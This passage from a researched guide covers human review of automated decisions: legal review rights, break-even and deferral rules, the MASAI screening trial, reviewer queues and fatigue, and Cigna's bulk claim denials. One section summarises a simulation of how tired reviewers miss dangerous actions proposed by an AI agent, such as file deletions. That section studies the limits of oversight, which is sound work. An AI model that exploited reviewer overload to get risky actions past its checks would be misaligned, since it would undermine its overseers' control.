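Once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the special rights to human intervention and to contest it no longer apply. Unless another law provides an appeal, someone whose case went to a mediocre reviewer can therefore have fewer rights than someone whose case was decided by software alone. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving people the right to contest any significant decision in which software played a substantial part. Crick similarly argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system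 as technical controls, and notes that people may not know AI influenced a decision.

The dispute is partly about two different rights, one to have a human make the first decision and the other to have a human reconsider it. The evidence gives little reason to expect that a human will make the first decision more accurate in general. A right to reconsideration by someone with new evidence and real power to change the decision is easier to defend, because Davis could have used it to supply her correct address. The law may allow weak review before the decision and still require strong review afterwards, and an organisation should take this into account when choosing where to put its best reviewers.

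### Requirements by jurisdiction

| Law and date | Who may review | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22, since May 2018 | Someone competent who considers all relevant data | Before effect, or the decision is solely automated; afterwards on request | To change the decision |
| EU: AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | People with competence, training, authority and support; two for remote biometric matches | During use; before anyone acts on a biometric match | To override an output or stop the system |
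| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 | Someone meaningfully involved, which the Act does not define | Before effect, or the decision is solely automated; afterwards on request | To change the outcome, according to the ICO |
| California: privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Someone who can interpret the output and analyses other relevant information | Before the decision, or on appeal | To make, change or overturn the decision |
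| Canada: federal directive, since 2020 | An official for each Level III or IV case; deputy head or Treasury Board for the system | Before the decision; before launch | To make the final decision; to refuse approval of the system |
| Arizona: HB 2175, since 1 July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Before a medical-necessity refusal | To decide by independent medical judgement |
| California: SB 1120, since 1 January 2025 | A licensed clinician competent in the issues involved | Before software's advice can deny, delay or modify care | To decide medical necessity |

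## Select the cases that people review

If the invented benefits agency picks its 240 daily reviews at random, they cover only about seven of the day's 30 errors. It can do better by choosing decisions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. To choose them, it needs to know how likely an error must be before a review is worth its cost.

### The break-even rule

Take a single decision with a chance p of being wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with a probability equal to her catch rate, d, and avoids a loss of L. The expected benefit of the review is p × d × L. If the decision is right, she changes it to a wrong one at the wrong-override rate, f, and causes a loss of M, so the expected damage is (1 − p) × f × M. Whatever she decides, the review costs c in working time and D in delay. Review pays when

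p × d × L > c + D + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose that at the agency an uncorrected error and a wrong override each cost $1,000. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors they see and spoil 2 per cent of the correct decisions. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time costs $12 and the delay costs $1. The two sides are equal when

p = (c + D + f × M) / (d × L + f × M) = 33 / 720 ≈ 4.6 per cent

The agency's average decision has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong. Reviewing it has an expected benefit of $21 and costs $32.40, so the agency should not review it. If the software flags a case with a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of review is $84 and the cost is $30.60, so the case is worth reviewing.

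If the agency counted only errors, it would review every decision, because that would leave it with 1.6 fewer errors a day. Avoiding those errors would save $1,600, but the reviews would cost $13,000 in time and delay.

The break-even point also depends on the harm and on the reviewers. For a patient awaiting surgery, an uncorrected error might cost $10,000, which would put the break-even point at about a 0.5 per cent chance of error. If reviewers saw only the software's own records and caught just 30 per cent of errors, the break-even point would rise to about 10 per cent. If they instead wrongly changed only one correct decision in 200, it would fall to 2.6 per cent, and even the average case would be worth reviewing.

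The rule applies only where the law leaves the agency a choice. Decisions that nobody reviews may count as solely automated, so the agency has to include the cost of the required safeguards.

### Fixed triggers

The simplest way to select cases is to list the features that send a decision to a person. The agency could review every termination for someone with an operation booked, every debt above $5,000, and every decision that relies on an address the claimant hasn't confirmed. Arizona's law takes this approach by requiring a person to review refusals based on medical necessity.

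To choose its triggers, the agency can take past cases for which it has established the right answers, calculate the share of wrong decisions among those with each feature, and compare that share with the break-even point. It should calculate the break-even point using the loss for that kind of case, so a trigger for booked operations can be worthwhile even if few of the decisions are wrong.

Staff and claimants can understand a trigger, and it works even when the software reports no doubt. The trigger for unconfirmed addresses would have selected Davis's case. But triggers miss problems nobody thought of, and people can learn to keep a claim just below a limit. A trigger also keeps selecting cases after programmers have fixed the fault behind it, so the agency should recalculate the shares regularly.

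### Confidence thresholds

Many models estimate the probability of each possible answer. The software can decide the case when the highest probability is above a threshold, and otherwise hand it to a person, which is called deferral. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in research on character recognition that began in the 1950s. Deciding automatically has an expected cost equal to the chance of an error times the cost of an error. Deferral has a fixed cost. Under Chow's rule, the software should defer when

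1 − confidence > cost of deferral / cost of an error

If the agency's reviewers were perfect, deferral would cost only the $13 for time and delay. The software would defer every case where its decision had more than a 1.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which includes the average case. The agency can add the average cost of its reviewers' mistakes to the $13, but the total is still the same for every case.

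Low confidence alone is a poor guide to which cases people should review. Software calculates its confidence from the records it has, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong decision when a false address like Davis's looks correct in those records. An error in the rules may not lower the confidence at all. For example, the arithmetic in Robodebt's income averaging involved no uncertainty.

The person may also be no better than the software. If the software gives a hotel review a 60 per cent chance of being fake, sending it to people who are right only 55 per cent of the time, like those in the earlier experiment, would make a wrong decision more likely.

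### Learning to defer

In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed an approach called learning to defer, which also takes account of how well the person would do. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the correct answer and the decision that the person made.
2. Train a model to estimate the probability of each answer from the record.
3. Train a second model to estimate, from the same record, the probability that the person would be right.
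4. For each new case, defer if the person is more likely to be right than the software.

Suppose the software has a 70 per cent chance of being right about one claim and the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance. For another claim, the software's chance is 90 per cent and the reviewer's is 97 per cent, perhaps because she can phone the employer. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, the reviewer would decide the first claim and the software would decide the second, so each claim would go to whichever is less likely to be right.

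When an uncorrected error and a wrong override cost the same, this comparison matches the break-even rule exactly. The agency should defer if the reviewer's lead times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review. For the second claim, a lead of seven percentage points is worth $70, and the review costs $13 in time and delay.

Some researchers train both models together, so that the software specialises in the cases it will keep. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against this for practical use. If several reviewers are off sick, the software has to decide the cases it handles worst. Separate training avoids this and seems the safer choice for a public agency, whose staffing varies from week to week.

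### Assigning fraud cases to several experts

An agency with several reviewers also has to decide who gets each case. If one reviewer is better than the others at everything, a rule that assigns each case separately will give her every case. Alves and colleagues propose a method, DeCCaF, that assigns cases within a limit on each person's workload.

One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each expert would judge it correctly. The second model covers the whole team and uses the expert's identity as an input. It therefore needs only one expert's decision on each past case, which is usually all an organisation has. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, at once to get the best expected result without exceeding anyone's capacity. Assigning cases one by one can fill the best expert's day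 with cases that a colleague would have judged equally well.

The researchers, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on a public dataset of a million artificial applications for bank accounts. The dataset's creators had modelled these on real applications, and 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the software and nine simulated analysts each decided about a tenth of the flagged cases. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and the score that the separate model gave it.

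The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting each accepted fraudulent application as 1. The alert model flagged either 5 or 15 per cent of honest applications. The rival method also learns to defer, but it passes a case to the next-best expert when its first choice has no time left.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Reject every alert | Software alone | Random assignment | Rival method | DeCCaF |
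|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average saving of 8.4 per cent, which is close to DeCCaF's lead over the rival method in the table. In the second row, sharing the cases at random between the experts and the software cut the cost from 4.58 to 4.0. Assigning them well cut it further, to 3.4, so choosing the right expert reduced the cost by about as much as using experts at all.

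However, the simulation favoured the analysts. Its designers made sure that each analyst's decisions would cost less on average than rejecting every alert, and they did not count the analysts' pay, so real fraud analysts may be less useful.

In the first row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. When wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost very little, the model of the experts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would have. An organisation should therefore test whether it can predict its reviewers' mistakes before it relies on such a model. If it can't, random assignment is simpler and may work just as well.

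Assigning cases well can also make a good reviewer look bad, because she gets the hardest ones. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each expert randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare people fairly and the system has suitable data for retraining.

### Reviewers whose abilities are unknown or changing

DeCCaF learns about its experts from past decisions, which a new agency won't have. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) presents a method that learns while in use. After each decision, it updates its estimate of how well that person or model handles that kind of case. When someone has received more than their planned share of the work, it subtracts a growing penalty from their score so that later cases go to others.

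They also prove what the best assignment would be if everyone's abilities were known. With one person and one model, the person should get the cases where her accuracy exceeds the model's by the most, up to the limit of her time. These aren't necessarily the cases where she is most accurate, or where the model is least confident. If she is right 99 per cent of the time on simple claims and the model 98 per cent, her time is better spent on claims where she is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 60 per cent.

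The researchers tested the method on images, text and tables, and it made fewer errors than random assignment on every dataset. Having to learn as it went added errors, though. In one test, the method divided medical images from one hospital between two models, each trained at a different hospital. It got about 23 per cent wrong when each model took half the images, compared with 16 per cent for a version that had learned from all the test data in advance and had no workload limits.

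In another test, assigning 100 cases together gave slightly better results than assigning them one by one, but caused some delay. Very large batches did worse because the system learned too slowly.

In the experiments, the correct answer was assumed to arrive straight after each decision. A benefits agency may have to wait months for an appeal, or may never hear from the claimant. It would learn much more slowly unless it paid to have some decisions checked promptly.

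People's accuracy also changes during a day or a week, for example because they tire. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a system that accounts for this by using the reviewer's recent record and the time. They tested it on everyday images with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Overall accuracy rose from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent for the person whose performance fell most sharply, and from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent for another. The gains were similar when they replayed the real people's answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

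Most of the improvement came from learning how the reviewer's performance usually varied over time. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. An organisation might therefore gain a lot just by sending difficult cases at the hours when its reviewers usually do best. Feedback became more useful when the reviewer didn't follow the usual pattern.

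The system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it defers to her. If it stops deferring to her when she is tired, it has no data to show when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring a case to her occasionally. They also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and that software which takes over whenever it rates the person as unreliable reduces human oversight. If the rating is wrong, there may be no one checking the software's decisions.

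### One radiologist or two

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The trial tested whether an AI score could be used to select which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

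In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or higher, and the radiologists looked at these marks after reading the images without them.

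In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues selected reviewers as well as cases. As a further safeguard, they allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read examinations that would have a single reader.

In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers were in the tenth of examinations that it scored highest. An examination in that tenth was about 60 to 80 times as likely to contain such a cancer as one outside it, so a second reading is much more likely to find a cancer there.

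| Result | AI score decides | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers. The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

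Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. They show what screening missed, although not all of them were visible on the earlier mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

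The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, and it narrowly met that limit. The trial doesn't show that the method reduced interval cancers, because the 12 per cent difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is a stronger claim than the confidence interval supports.

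Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped these women, but some of the cancers might never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found that the increase consisted mainly of small invasive cancers, with no rise in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is somewhat reassuring.

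MASAI can't separate the effect of choosing cases from the effect of marking suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean trial that suggests the marks matter. A single radiologist read each examination, and AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8 per cent. The safest reading of MASAI is that the selection saved a great deal of work without a detectable loss, while the marks may explain much of the gain in cancers found.

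The trial supports giving riskier cases more review. But at least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital could leave low-scoring cases to the software. In remarks quoted by AJMC, Gommers claims only that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

### Poor calibration

The break-even rule needs accurate probabilities. Software is well calibrated if about 12 of every 100 cases that it rates at 12 per cent turn out to be wrong. In the fraud experiment, the classifier's estimates were off by an average of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the setting. At the invented agency, where the break-even point is 4.6 per cent, a similar error could give a case with an 8 per cent chance of being wrong a rating of 3 per cent, which is too low for the case to be reviewed.

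To check calibration, the agency can group past cases by rating and compare each group's average rating with the share of its cases that were decided wrongly. It should repeat the check after any change in the software, the claimants or the law. For example, a model trained on older cases would not have lowered its confidence when Australia changed its law on payment cancellations.

### Unequal review across groups

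Selecting cases for review can treat groups unequally even if the software makes the same number of errors in each group. Suppose that half of the agency's claimants have long records and half have recently moved to the area. The software gets 15 of 500 decisions wrong in each group. But it has little information about the newcomers and wrongly reports high confidence in their cases, so it flags fewer of those cases for review.

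| | Long-standing claimants | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 15 | 15 |
| Cases flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Errors among flagged cases | 10 | 2 |
| Errors corrected | 7 | 1.4 |
| Wrong overrides | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 9.4 | 14 |

The selection has removed more than a third of the errors for one group and hardly any for the other, although it looks successful overall because 12 per cent of the flagged cases are wrong. The long-standing claimants also face most of the delays.

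The agency can find this problem by calculating the share of each group's errors that reach a reviewer. It could then flag more of the newcomers' cases, for instance by flagging anyone with less than a year of records. Some of these extra reviews may fall below the break-even point, so the agency has to decide how much extra cost to accept for more equal protection. A system that minimises only the total cost of errors doesn't account for fairness between applicants, which Alves and colleagues leave to future work.

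### Unflagged errors and the random sample

In this example, the agency flags 100 cases that contain 12 of the day's 30 errors. The other 900 contain 18, so 2 per cent of them are wrong. Under the break-even rule, none of these 900 cases is worth reviewing, yet together they contain most of the errors. Similarly, in the earlier mammography studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the top-scoring tenth of examinations contained only 45 per cent of the interval cancers.

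If reviewers see only flagged cases, nobody learns whether the rest were decided correctly. The agency may conclude that its software rarely makes mistakes outside the flagged group. If it then retrains the software on the reviewers' decisions, the same errors will stay hidden. MASAI avoided this problem because Sweden's cancer registry recorded the cancers of all the women, whatever their score. There is no such registry of wrong benefit decisions, and many people who lose a benefit never appeal.

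The agency therefore needs to review a random sample of the unflagged cases too. Reviewing 20 a day would cover 5,000 a year, including about 100 errors if 2 per cent are wrong. By the break-even rule, each of these reviews loses $18.60, or $372 a day in total. The agency can afford this because reviewing the 100 flagged cases gains $5,340 a day. Without the sample, it would have to guess how many unflagged decisions are wrong, so it couldn't apply the rule properly.

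People reviewing the sample need evidence from outside the software's records, such as what the claimant says in a call. The agency should also mix the sampled cases with the flagged ones and hide the software's ratings until reviewers have recorded a first view. Otherwise they may take the lack of a flag as a sign that the decision is right.

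## Match the number of reviews to the people available

The invented benefits agency now sends its ten reviewers about 120 cases a day, 100 flagged by the software and 20 from the random sample. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,800 of the 3,600 minutes available, so the reviewers' utilisation, the share of their time that incoming reviews take up, is 50 per cent. A manager who thinks the other half is wasted might lower the threshold until 240 cases arrive each day, which would fill the time exactly.

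That would work only if exactly 240 cases came every day and each took exactly 15 minutes. In practice, 260 cases would come on some days, and the reviewers would have no spare time later to clear the extra 20. The agency could complete 240 reviews a day in the earlier examples because it picked the cases itself and stopped when the time ran out. When the software determines the number of cases, the agency needs some spare reviewer time.

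### Utilisation and waiting time

For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average time that a case waits before its review begins:

average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here u is utilisation, and v measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, which statisticians call the squared coefficient of variation. The value of v is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.

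The table applies the formula to one specialist whose reviews take 20 minutes on average.

| Utilisation | v | Cases arriving per hour | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 2.1 | 47 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.7 | 180 minutes | 8.1 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.85 | 380 minutes | 18 |
| 90% | 4 | 2.7 | 450 minutes | 20 |

Raising utilisation from 90 to 95 per cent adds about one case every seven hours but doubles the wait. A busy specialist rarely has a free moment to catch up, so the delay from one slow morning lasts a long time. These waits are averages. Under the most common assumption about how review times vary, one case in ten would wait more than seven hours at 90 per cent utilisation.

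Variation lengthens waits because a long review holds up everyone behind it. Suppose 11 of every 12 reviews take 8 minutes and the twelfth takes just over two and a half hours. The average is still 20 minutes, but v is about 4, and the wait at 90 per cent utilisation rises from 180 minutes to 450.

The last column comes from Little's law, which holds for any queue that isn't growing or shrinking over the long run:

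average number waiting = arrivals per hour × average wait in hours

A manager can check a claim about delays by dividing the number of cases usually waiting by the number that arrive each hour. If about 60 cases are usually waiting and 12 arrive each hour, the average wait is about five hours, even if the monthly report gives a different figure.

### What the best expert costs in delay

Sending every hard case to the best expert can cause long delays, even if it looks sensible for each case alone. Suppose 2.85 hard cases arrive each hour and each takes 20 minutes. The expert would be busy 95 per cent of the time, and the average case would wait 380 minutes, longer than a reviewer's six-hour day. If a colleague shared the queue, so that whoever was free took the next case, the average wait would fall to about six minutes.

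To see whether the expert is worth the wait, suppose that 12 per cent of these cases are decided wrongly, an uncorrected error costs $1,000, and the expert catches 80 per cent of errors while the colleague catches 70 per cent. If they share the work equally, they catch 75 per cent between them. Giving every case to the expert would save 0.12 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $6 per case but add about six hours of delay. This is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs less than about $1. Hard cases probably also vary more than ordinary ones in how long they take to review, which would make the expert's queue longer still.

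An agency can reserve the expert for the few cases where she is much better than her colleagues, such as those that need knowledge they lack. It should measure her utilisation separately, because a team that is busy half the time on average can include one person who is busy all the time.

### Missed errors that return as work

Errors that get past reviewers can come back as complaints and corrections, which take up more of the team's time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add this to the waiting-time formula. In their model, a team either handles a case by hand or lets AI draft an answer, which a person then checks. A longer check catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last, and no amount of checking finds them all. Missed errors return to the same team. The average AI-assisted case therefore takes

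checking time + chance of a missed error × average time to put it right

In the paper's example, a case takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, and 15 per cent of cases return later for more than two hours of extra work. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but v rises from 0.1 to 1.25.

With these figures, AI can lengthen the wait even though it shortens the average time per case. If five cases arrive every ten hours on average, the wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine arrive, it is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 7.6 cases arrive every ten hours. A manager who measured only the average time per case would report a 15 per cent saving in both situations.

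The model also explains why busy reviewers check less. Each minute spent on one draft delays every case behind it, so the cost of a minute rises with the queue. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors and delay as low as possible should check a draft only if

perceived chance of an error > cost of an hour's delay to the queue / (errors' rate of discovery per hour × cost of a missed error)

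In one simulation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common. Checking them took more time, the queue grew, and the chance of error needed to trigger a check rose from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent. A draft with a 25 per cent chance of error would have been checked before the change but not after it. Drafts above the new threshold also received shorter checks.

The reviewers in this simulation apply much the same logic as the break-even rule, with a penalty for delay that depends on the queue, so they aren't being lazy or biased. In a real office, though, each reviewer may make this adjustment privately and give too little weight to harm to claimants. It is better for managers to raise the threshold openly, so that they know how many risky cases go unchecked.

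AI assistance can relieve an overloaded team only if checking and rework together take less time than doing the case by hand, and enough cases go through the AI. Suppose a team can do one hour of work per hour and 1.1 cases arrive each hour. By hand, the backlog would keep growing. With the AI in the illustration, the team could keep up only by sending it at least 61 per cent of cases. If 1.2 cases arrived each hour, even sending it every case would not be enough.

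Rework is hard to count. If appeals go to a tribunal, the agency that made the errors may never see the hours spent correcting them, which would make its AI look more efficient than it is.

The model uses illustrative numbers, not data from a real workplace. It represents the team as a single pool of attention, although the bottleneck is often a few senior people. In the model, cases arrive at random and are equally suited to AI, the AI doesn't improve, and a careful check doesn't make the remaining errors less serious. Real work tends to arrive in bursts, such as before deadlines, which makes waits longer. If careful checks catch the worst errors first, rework will be lighter than the model predicts.

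### How volume lowers the quality of review

When cases arrive faster than people can review them properly, the simplest response is to spend less time on each, but this can make the reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and a smaller share of those patents is valid. Promotions ought to go to the better examiners, so the lost time is a more likely explanation than a lack of skill.

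Tiredness can lower the quality of reviews even if reviewers spend the same time on each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day's work was 50. One example can't show that the workload caused the error, but the workload was plainly too heavy to be a fair test of anyone's skill.

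People also tend to miss things they rarely find, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

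These percentages are for X-rays, so they don't transfer directly to the invented agency's benefit files. But the effect is another reason to select cases carefully. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases finds an error in about one file in eight, while one who sees a random selection finds at most one in 33 and may stop expecting any. Sending the same reviewers more low-risk cases may therefore lower the share of errors they catch in the risky ones too.

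### Simulations of tired reviewers

Sending every case to a person may be less safe than sending only some, if each extra case makes the reviewer less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this with 125 actions that an AI agent might take on a computer, such as deleting files. Software gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

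| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. The safest number to review was still far more than the reviewer could handle while fresh. Someone who began to tire after ten actions did best reviewing 80. The software was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, so having even an exhausted reviewer check an action was better than letting it through unseen.

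Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says that the result follows directly from that assumption. One person also labelled which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and the set was deliberately built to include many difficult ones. The simulation gives a reason to test whether an organisation is sending its reviewers too much to review, but the 64 per cent figure is not reliable enough to copy.

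Zhang and colleagues modelled reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire. Their system decides whether to send a person another case based partly on how many they have already reviewed. In tests on several sets of images, dividing the work between the person and the AI was more accurate than giving all of it to either. Accuracy counts harmless and disastrous mistakes alike, so it isn't the same as safety.

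Their fatigue curves are also assumptions, though they took the general shape from psychological research. For one set of everyday images, the simulated person's accuracy fell as low as 40 to 50 per cent, while the AI was right 65 per cent of the time. At those accuracy levels, handing later cases to the AI is bound to help. The simulated reviewers also didn't recover until the next session, so the tests can't show whether a break would have helped as much as a new algorithm.

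An agency can measure how fatigue affects its own reviewers by giving them cases with known answers at random points in the day and comparing their catch rate after 5, 10 and 20 reviews. Cases must arrive in random order, because if the hard ones usually come in the afternoon, a drop in the catch rate caused by their difficulty will look like fatigue.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

The reviewers at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had medical degrees and formal authority over each claim. Over two months in 2022, these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to internal documents described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month.

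At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that the company didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that doctors then signed the refusals in batches, without seeing patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," says a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

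Reviewing each of those 60,000 claims for five minutes would have taken 5,000 hours. A doctor who reviewed claims for six hours a day over 21 working days would have had 126 hours, so Cigna would have needed about 40 doctors to do that one doctor's work. A team that spends 1.2 seconds on each case never builds up a backlog, so an organisation without a backlog can't conclude that it has enough reviewers unless it also knows how long they spend on each case.

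Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This explains why a company would want to automate approvals, but the complaint is about refusals. Still, the speed of the refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. If the codes were enough to decide a claim, a doctor who spent five minutes on it might have reached the same result.

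Patients sued Cigna in California federal court in July 2023, alleging that state law required it to examine each claim individually. Cigna has since won part of the case. The judge rejected some of the legal claims because they were filed too late, and accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

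The plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The two sides had proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The same document gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California court has not yet ruled on the remaining claims, so the alleged breach of state law is unproven.

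### Remedies for an overloaded team

Suppose the invented agency's software starts flagging more cases, so that 300 a day need a 15-minute review. Its ten reviewers can complete 240 a day if they work without a pause. The table compares the agency's options.

| Remedy | Reviewers | Reviews a day | Utilisation | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 240 | 100% | The backlog grows by 60 a day |
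| Priority queue alone | 10 | 240 | 100% | The backlog still grows by 60 a day, but consists of less urgent cases |
| More staff | 16 | 300 | 78% | None |
| Fewer cases | 10 | 190 | 79% | 110 a day go ahead without review |
| Daily cap and a declared default | 10 | 200 | 83% | 100 a day follow the default |

Hiring is the best remedy if all 300 reviews are worth their cost and the new reviewers are competent. Before hiring anyone, the agency should check whether its existing reviewers share a queue. If ten specialists had separate queues, were each busy 90 per cent of the time and took an average of 20 minutes per review, the average case would wait 180 minutes. If they shared one queue, the wait would be about 13 minutes, because no case would sit behind a long review while another specialist was free. Sharing a queue requires people who can do each other's work, so it suits ordinary cases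 better than those that need rare expertise.

Hiring helps less when the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The workload can keep growing wherever anyone can use AI to produce more submissions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the increase to AI.

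Naito proposes limiting how much work an office accepts for review, measured by features that software can count, such as pages and references. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most simulations, this advantage disappeared if the limit lost its effect within about six years. The limit also makes some people wait for reasons unrelated to the merit of their case. This is harder to defend when the applicant is someone who needs medical insurance than when it is a company with 50 patent applications.

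The benefits agency has an easier option because most of its workload comes from its own software. Although it can't stop people from applying for benefits, it can keep the software from proposing 300 doubtful terminations a day. If a faulty update caused the increase, the agency should fix the update first.

The agency can also send fewer cases to people by raising its break-even point as the queue grows. If congestion raised the cost of delay from $1 to $30 a case, the break-even chance of error in the earlier example would rise from 4.6 to 8.6 per cent. The agency shouldn't drop its random sample to save time, though, because the sample is its only way to find errors among unflagged cases.

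The right sample size depends on how many people are available to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studied a system in which software may decide a type of transaction only if recent random checks show that its error rate is low enough. Too few checks delayed automation, while too many took up the time that automation was supposed to save. In one of three tests with simulated checks, the software decided 81 per cent of transactions, but people still had to review 43 per cent of all transactions because they were checking so many of the software's decisions.

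A priority queue helps urgent cases at the expense of others. The specialist with 90 per cent utilisation has an average wait of 180 minutes per case. If she always takes urgent cases next, and they make up a fifth of the total, they wait 22 minutes on average and the rest wait 220. The average over all cases is still 180. If staff learn to mark four fifths of cases as urgent, those wait 64 minutes on average and the rest almost 11 hours. The agency should therefore define urgency by facts that someone can verify, such as a date for surgery. It should also set a maximum wait after which any case moves to the front, because an overloaded team may otherwise never reach the ordinary cases.

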